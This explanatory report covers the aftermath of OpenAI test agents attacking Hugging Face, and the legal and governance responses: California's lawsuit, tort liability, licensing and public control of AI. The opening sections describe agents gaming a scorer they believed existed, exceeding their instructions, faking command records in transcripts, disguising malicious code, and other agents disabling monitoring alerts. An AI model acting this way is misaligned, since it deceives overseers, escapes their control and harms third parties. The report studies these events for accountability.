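In ExploitGym, an agent must retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into a program. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to generate flags without breaking in, but they believed the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. OpenAI had never set up such a check, but hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool it, and that search led to the attack on Hugging Face.

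One agent coordinated much of this effort, handing out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks but gave the group useful information. Of the 533 agents on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined, though they recognised that it was outside their instructions.

The agents also tampered with the evidence. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. Wijk and colleagues found only fakes that were small tests, but they could not rule out more convincing ones, and neither could a court that relied on the same transcripts.

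Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the researchers had AI agents read most of them. This used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One reading agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

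OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked or how well the company responded. METR had described what a fuller investigation would need in a post published just before that agreement. According to The Decoder, this includes searching the training data for similar incidents and removing parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

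Wijk and colleagues are unusually frank about the pressure on an invited reviewer. They say that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by concern that the report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in after future incidents, but they stand by their conclusions. An attorney general doesn't face this pressure because the office can investigate without a company's invitation.

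In a comment on the report, posted under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, a reader wanted investigators to have the same access as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes in the United States. The NTSB can demand evidence but does not punish anyone, and American law keeps its findings on the cause of a crash out of lawsuits for damages. A similar body for AI could therefore compel a company to cooperate without giving it as much reason to hide its mistakes.

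### California's case against OpenAI

State officials first sought to preserve the evidence. On 3 August 2026 the attorneys general of 15 states, led by Iowa's, demanded transparency from OpenAI about the attack (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). They told the company to keep everything related to it (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Later that month Alabama issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California had issued its own by October, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November.

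No court has tested California's claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* had already described this law as deliberately broad enough to cover new kinds of deception. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its containment was too weak.

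The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. California argues that the danger to everyone with a computer on the internet outweighs any social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

These claims address the questions that METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine. To prove deception, California would have to compare OpenAI's public assurances with what its staff knew at the time. Emails and testimony about the alarm of 27 June would matter more than the agents' reasoning. California has also cited later events. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered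 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

In the complaint, the California Attorney General says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. But METR and Redwood's investigation could not have produced this number, because the other incidents were outside its scope.

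### Whether OpenAI held back evidence

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the state, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI responded to the subpoenas with only some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is accurate, three invited researchers saw far more of the raw evidence than California obtained with subpoenas.

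OpenAI had reasons to treat the researchers and California differently. It could redact what the researchers published, and they had agreed not to judge its conduct, but anything it gave California could be used against it in court. A company can also negotiate over a subpoena. If it objects that a request is too broad or covers privileged legal advice, the state must persuade a judge to enforce it.

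OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had not found another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

OpenAI's complaint that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem has some merit, given Anthropic's own four break-ins. But TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta had said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too. Showing that rivals had similar accidents also wouldn't answer the deception claim, which depends on what OpenAI told its customers and the public.

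The case may discourage other developers from counting their incidents. OpenAI told the state about more than 80 incidents, and Bonta included that number in his announcement of the lawsuit.

### What a court could order

Myrow quotes Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, who says a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Such records can be revealing, as were the emails among OpenAI's founders that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Myrow adds that the public may learn much less if the two sides settle before trial.

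California wants OpenAI to set up monitoring and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, return money it gained through unfair competition and pay civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

The size of those penalties depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by the foundation and one by the company, the total would be $400,000, which a business with a $40 billion run rate takes in about every five minutes. If it counted misleading assurances to a million customers (a hypothetical number) in the same way, the total would be $5 billion.

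A court order would probably matter more than the money, but it would be hard to write. An order to use "reasonable" containment would leave OpenAI to decide what that meant, and one that specified the software would soon be out of date. A judge could appoint an independent monitor to check compliance and report back. Unlike METR at Anthropic, the monitor would stay until the court was satisfied.

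### Why the case does not rest on SB 53

On the first page of the complaint, the California Attorney General listed only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute. He did not list SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, which allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, 400 times the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law.

SB 53 may not fit the incident well. Most of the incidents it requires companies to report involve serious harm, and the alleged breaches of "internal policies" would violate it only if OpenAI's published framework contained the same rules. The two older laws don't depend on OpenAI's framework, and they can cover a prototype that never went on sale.

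This is only weak evidence of a gap in SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state use a breach of another law to show that a practice was unlawful, so the state could still rely on SB 53. California could also add a claim later if discovery revealed a clear breach of OpenAI's framework.

### Federal and Australian inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating the whole industry. Axios reported in September that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It was still open in mid-November, and Myrow notes that such investigations can take years. The FTC can demand documents from several developers and compare them, so it is better placed than California to test OpenAI's claim that everyone has the same problem. But it normally keeps what it collects confidential unless it brings or settles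 a case, so the public may wait a long time for the comparison.

Myrow reports that in June one of OpenAI's agents also hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics. An Australian parliamentary inquiry can question the officials who run such systems about what the agents took and when anyone noticed. It would have much more trouble compelling OpenAI's executives to testify or obtaining records held in San Francisco, so it would depend on the company's cooperation or on what American officials uncovered.

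### Negligence and strict liability

The threat of lawsuits can also affect companies that nobody has sued. A developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent that harm, even when no regulator has thought of the danger.

The strength of this reason depends partly on what the injured person must prove. Under **negligence**, they must show that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. One common test compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose a better sandbox costs $5 million and would remove a 10% chance of a $100 million break-in. It would prevent $10 million of expected harm, so a company that refuses to buy it is probably negligent.

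Under **strict liability**, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. OpenAI has admitted that its agents attacked Hugging Face, so if strict liability applied, the two sides would mostly argue about how much damage the agents did. In a negligence case, they would also have to argue about what the engineers knew, which safeguards were available and whether other developers used them. Common practice in an industry is evidence of reasonable care, but courts can decide that a whole industry is careless.

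American courts mostly reserve strict liability for defective products and for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. People who sue AI companies over their products often plead both kinds, as in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), which also names Sam Altman personally. Product liability is a much better fit for a chatbot that someone has used than for a prototype that escaped from a test. To hold a developer strictly liable for the prototype, a court would have to accept that testing such models is abnormally dangerous.

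Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should hold AI developers strictly liable for harm their systems cause. He argues that courts can't easily judge whether a developer was careful enough when nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe. The developer knows most about the risk, so it should bear the cost of misjudging it. The main objection is that a developer would pay for all the harm its models cause but earn only part of the benefit they bring, so it might abandon work that would do more good than harm.

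### When the harm is larger than the company

No court can collect more than a company has. To use invented numbers, suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $2 trillion. The expected harm is

1% × $2,000 billion = $20 billion a year

but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is

1% × $100 billion = $1 billion a year

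A safeguard that costs $2 billion a year would halve the risk. It would save the public $10 billion a year but save the company only $0.5 billion under strict liability. A company that cared only about money would not buy it.

Weil's answer is to make companies pay in advance, through their smaller accidents. If an accident that a company can afford to pay for could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the risk it took. In the example, the company will never pay for $1.9 trillion of the possible harm, which comes to $19 billion a year. If there is also a 50% chance each year of a near miss, the court would charge

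$19 billion ÷ 0.5 = $38 billion

for each one. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. Suppose that the company must buy $400 billion of cover on top of its own $100 billion, and that the premium exactly matches the expected payout.

| Rule | Company's expected cost per year without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Would it spend $2 billion on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, if it could pay in full | $20 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
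| Strict liability, with only $100 billion to lose | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| Negligence, with only $100 billion to lose | $1 billion | Nothing, if the safeguard counts as reasonable care | No |
| Strict liability with $400 billion of insurance | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| Strict liability with $38 billion for each near miss | $20 billion | $10 billion | Yes |

The near-miss row assumes that the safeguard also halves the number of near misses. A company would still save money by buying a safeguard that prevented small accidents but did nothing about catastrophes. Weil would therefore concentrate the extra damages on accidents whose prevention would also have reduced the larger risk. Courts would have to estimate the size of that reduction and the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts disagree widely about both.

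The approach also works only if near misses are fairly common. If the chance of a near miss were 10% a year, the damages would have to be $190 billion, which the company couldn't pay either. The approach would not address a danger that gave no warning.

American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court has said they should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, punitive damages of $38 billion would be 3,800 times that amount. The Court has sometimes also considered the harm that could have happened. Even so, a legislature would probably have to authorise damages on this scale, and they might still face a constitutional challenge. Damages this large would also give a company a strong reason to hide its near misses, so they would work only alongside reporting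 duties, protected whistleblowers and inspectors.

Insurance avoids some of these problems because the company pays before anything goes wrong. An insurer that might lose billions has a reason to inspect the company and to lower its premium if it improves its safeguards. But if the premium stays the same whatever the company does, insurance could make the company less careful, since someone else pays for its accidents. Insurers normally base prices on records of past losses, which don't exist for AI catastrophes. They would also be reluctant to offer $400 billion of cover for a single event, and nobody could cover the full $2 trillion.

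The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators must buy private insurance, and after a serious accident they all contribute to a shared pool. A similar pool would give AI companies a financial reason to monitor their rivals' safety. But the Act limits how much the industry has to pay, so the public still bears the risk of the worst accidents.

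No fund can compensate people killed in a catastrophe. For such dangers, the most useful part of California's lawsuit is its request for an order to make testing safer, because a court can grant one before the catastrophe happens. But Bonta could point to an attack that had already taken place, and a judge may be much less willing to restrain a company whose models have not yet hurt anyone.

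## Government control and who checks the government

Courts usually act after something has gone wrong. A government could step in earlier by deciding who may develop frontier AI, placing its own inspectors inside the companies or taking over the work itself. This would give officials powers that outside auditors lack, so it would matter a great deal who could overrule or dismiss those officials.

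### Licences and resident inspectors

Under a licensing system, nobody could train a model above some threshold without permission. A developer would apply before training began and explain how it planned to contain the model. The regulator could attach conditions and suspend the licence if the developer broke them. Sam Altman suggested such an agency to a US Senate committee in May 2023. The main advantage is that the developer has to make its case first. California must now prove in court that OpenAI's testing was unsafe, whereas a licensing agency could have refused to let the testing begin until OpenAI showed that its sandboxes worked.

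The US government has already used a licence requirement under existing law to force a frontier model off the market. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence. In his letter he threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic believed the reason was a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from helping with hacking. The company switched off both models for everyone rather than sort customers by nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known American use of export controls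 against a particular frontier model.

The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, but neither side disclosed what Anthropic had changed, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026). The government had shown that it could get a model withdrawn within a day without publishing a standard or its evidence, so outsiders could not judge whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. A permanent licensing agency would normally have to publish its rules and defend its refusals in court, which would make it slower but easier to hold to account.

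Resident inspectors would let a regulator see for itself what happens between applications. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two at every operating nuclear plant site. They can enter the control room and read the records, and the commission can order a shutdown if they find something serious. At OpenAI, a resident inspector could have watched staff handle the alarm of 27 June, and the company could not have sent the inspector away.

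Inspectors also need superiors who will act on what they find. The Federal Reserve supervised Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023. It concluded in a review the following month that its supervisors had seen many of the bank's weaknesses but had not pushed hard enough to get them fixed. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

The regulator must also be independent. By law, a president may remove a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. The same legal protection could prove just as weak for an AI regulator.

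### Public ownership

A government that owns part of a developer can influence it from inside, but how much depends on the rights attached to its shares. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, without a seat on the board. Earlier that year it had received a "golden share" in US Steel. The share pays nothing but lets the president block decisions such as moving production abroad. US Steel's charter gives this veto to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and to two government departments afterwards. A golden share in an AI company could include a veto over large training runs, and assigning that veto in the same way would give one person a great deal of power.

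Under full nationalisation, the state would own the project and employ its staff. The usual comparison is the Manhattan Project, through which the US government built the first atomic bombs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would end up running the project to build superintelligence. He thought this was better than leaving it to a chief executive. He argued that American laws, courts and military norms had lasted for centuries, while OpenAI's governance structure had collapsed the first time anyone tested it.

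A nationalised project would not have to please investors or compete with domestic rivals, though it might still race foreign governments. The president could stop it, and Congress could cut its funding or impeach the president. Congress's checks work only if it knows what the project is doing. Most members who voted to fund the Manhattan Project did not know what the money was for.

### An international project

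Several governments could own an AGI project together, so that no single head of state controlled it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) draws on the organisation that the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to build a worldwide system of communications satellites. Forethought thinks Intelsat, as a commercial venture, resembles AGI more closely than a weapons programme or a physics laboratory does. Intelsat also produced a working system that benefited the United States and its allies.

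Members' votes in Intelsat depended on their investment. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, but major decisions needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members. The United States could therefore block a major decision alone but could not approve one without other members. Permanent rules that took effect in 1973 capped any member's share at 40%.

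In an AGI project, the effect of such rules would depend on the default when members disagreed. If every large training run needed approval, the United States could stop one, and so could allies with more than 26.5% of the votes. If runs continued unless members voted to halt them, either side could keep a dangerous run going. The founders would have to choose the default before anyone knew which side would want to stop a run.

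Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of superintelligence, proposes a looser arrangement in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more companies would develop AGI, and people and institutions around the world could buy shares in them. The companies would strengthen their governance and follow rules set by their host government. That government would also reassure foreign investors that it would not seize their shares. Bostrom calls the model very imperfect, but he thinks it would be more practical than a new international body, especially if AGI arrives soon, and would give people in other countries a stake in its success.

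Forethought's model divides control among governments, while Bostrom's mainly spreads the profits. Sharing in the profits does not necessarily give investors any power over safety. Under Anthropic's listing terms, for example, the founders hold 50.1% of the general votes, so investors around the world could own most of the company and still be unable to stop a release.

| Design | Who could stop development | Who could remove or overrule them |
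|---|---|---|
| Licence | The regulator, by refusing or suspending the licence | The head of government may be able to dismiss its leaders, and a court could overturn its decision |
| Resident inspectors | The agency they report to | The same |
| Public stake | Whoever exercises the government's votes or veto, if the stake carries any | Usually the head of government |
| Nationalisation | The head of government | Voters, or the legislature by impeachment or a vote of no confidence |
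| Project modelled on Intelsat | Member governments, depending on the voting rules | Each government can replace its own representative |
| Bostrom's global investment | The company's board, or the host government under its own laws | Shareholders with enough votes, or the host country's voters |

### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

A regulator that cannot match a company's expertise may let the company do much of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this with Boeing. Boeing paid its own employees to examine its designs on the FAA's behalf. An FAA office with just over 40 staff oversaw the approximately 1,500 people who did this work.

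Boeing's 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by a panel that included aviation regulators from several countries, found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The Democratic majority on the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had withheld important information. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about this test, but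 the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees in this role who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

The committee also found that FAA managers sometimes overruled the agency's specialists at Boeing's urging. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX could have up to 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened during that time.

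More staff and higher pay would have helped FAA officials understand MCAS, but would have done less to make Boeing share bad news or to stop FAA managers from siding with the company. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer chooses for delegated work, and created penalties for supervisors who interfere with them.

Another official review, by a committee the transportation secretary appointed, concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and had contributed to aviation's excellent safety record. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. An AI regulator would have to recruit from a much smaller pool of experts and would have no comparable record of accidents to learn from. It would probably have to delegate too, so it matters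 who chooses and pays the people doing the work.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Boeing's regulator was too close to the company. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the government was also a customer, and it wanted fewer limits on the technology than the developer did. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow this out of concern about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security.

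In March the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to bar contractors from using the company's products, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was invalid and an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking out. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other by two votes to one.

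The D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's argument that Claude was a risk because its maker could influence it. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use, but the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The judges also cited occasions when Claude had reportedly refused the government's requests, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. They did not doubt the company's good intentions, but said the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

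The Pentagon has a serious argument that an elected government should decide how a country defends itself, and that a commander needs to know a system will not refuse a lawful order because a private company disapproves. Anthropic answers that a company may refuse to sell its product for some uses, and that the government can buy from someone else. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling would put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026).

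The majority's reasoning is awkward for anyone who hopes AI models will refuse to take part in abuses of power. Training a model to refuse illegitimate orders can help prevent a coup, but it also gives the developer the kind of influence that the court treated as a risk. Every developer has some of this influence over the models it trains, so the same reasoning might apply to Anthropic's rivals. A government would have to train its own models to remove the risk entirely.

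The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the ruling. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

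Anthropic kept its limits, but it could not impose them on the military's use of AI in general. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break in February, and said the agreement included similar protections. If a rival will accept terms that one developer rejects, the refusal mainly keeps that developer from taking part in uses it objects to, and does less to protect the public.

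### The Super Intelligence Force

The US government's main body for coordinating AI policy is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hegseth, who designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, is also a member and so helps set policy for the whole industry.

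The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October and must report to Trump within 120 days, by mid-February 2027. The task force asked the president's science advisers to study three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (*White House's AI task force gets to work*, Gold, 2026). Michael will build a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require these warnings.

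The Super Intelligence Force's leaders have told companies that delays in reporting incidents "will not be tolerated". But no new laws or rules were discussed at its first meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). No published account describes a power to license developers, fine them or halt a training run. The members' own agencies have stronger powers. Ferguson's commission is already investigating AI companies, and the Pentagon can refuse to buy from them.

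The Justice Department has a separate task force, which coordinates its AI cases and deals with the Super Intelligence Force on its behalf. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), prosecutors should notify this task force, if it asks, when they want to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges. This could keep prosecutors from duplicating one another's work, but it also gives senior officials a chance to slow a case they dislike.

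Nobody outside the administration has direct control over the Super Intelligence Force. Trump chose its leaders and can replace them. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, objected that the force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. A future president could abolish the force as easily as Trump created it.

### Concentrating, spreading or dividing control

Supporters of concentrating AI development in one public project think this would make oversight possible. Inspectors would have one organisation to watch instead of five or ten, they argue, and domestic companies would no longer have to race one another. The case depends on officials being able to recognise danger and on other countries not speeding up in response. Above all, it depends on Congress, the courts and the armed forces still being able to restrain a president who controlled the most powerful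 AI. Aschenbrenner trusts generals to refuse illegal orders. But Forethought's study of coups lists heads of state and military officials among the likely perpetrators, and AI might replace the people who can now restrain such leaders by refusing to obey them.

Others would spread control among several developers so that nobody can dominate. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) advises against a merger. It leaves open whether a single project would be more secure, since one project could spend more on protection but would also attract more determined spies. Those who favour several projects must assume that the leaders will stay close enough to check one another and that the rest can respond before one careless developer causes a disaster. If each of five independent projects had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be almost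 10%.

A third group would divide control over each project among the company, the state and outside evaluators. Suppose that each of the three would recognise 60% of dangerous releases but would wrongly object to 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes were independent. These are invented numbers, but they show how much depends on the voting rule:

| Who must object to stop a release | Dangerous releases stopped | Safe releases blocked |
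|---|---|---|
| One body that decides alone | 60% | 10% |
| Any one of three bodies | 94% | 27% |
| Any two of three bodies | 65% | 3% |

If any one of the three bodies can stop a release, they catch far more dangerous models than a single body would, but they also block more than a quarter of the safe ones. Requiring two objections nearly eliminates false alarms, but the three bodies are then only slightly better than one at catching dangerous models. ARI's 72-hour emergency orders would be a compromise, since officials could act alone at first but would need a court to extend the halt.

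The benefit in the table disappears if the three bodies always make the same mistakes, because they then perform no better than one. This could happen if the state and the evaluators both relied on the company's data, as the FAA relied on Boeing's. It could also happen if the company and the evaluators were afraid to contradict the government. People who want to divide control must therefore assume that an evaluator can keep working after losing a developer's goodwill, and that a developer can refuse a president without losing its business.
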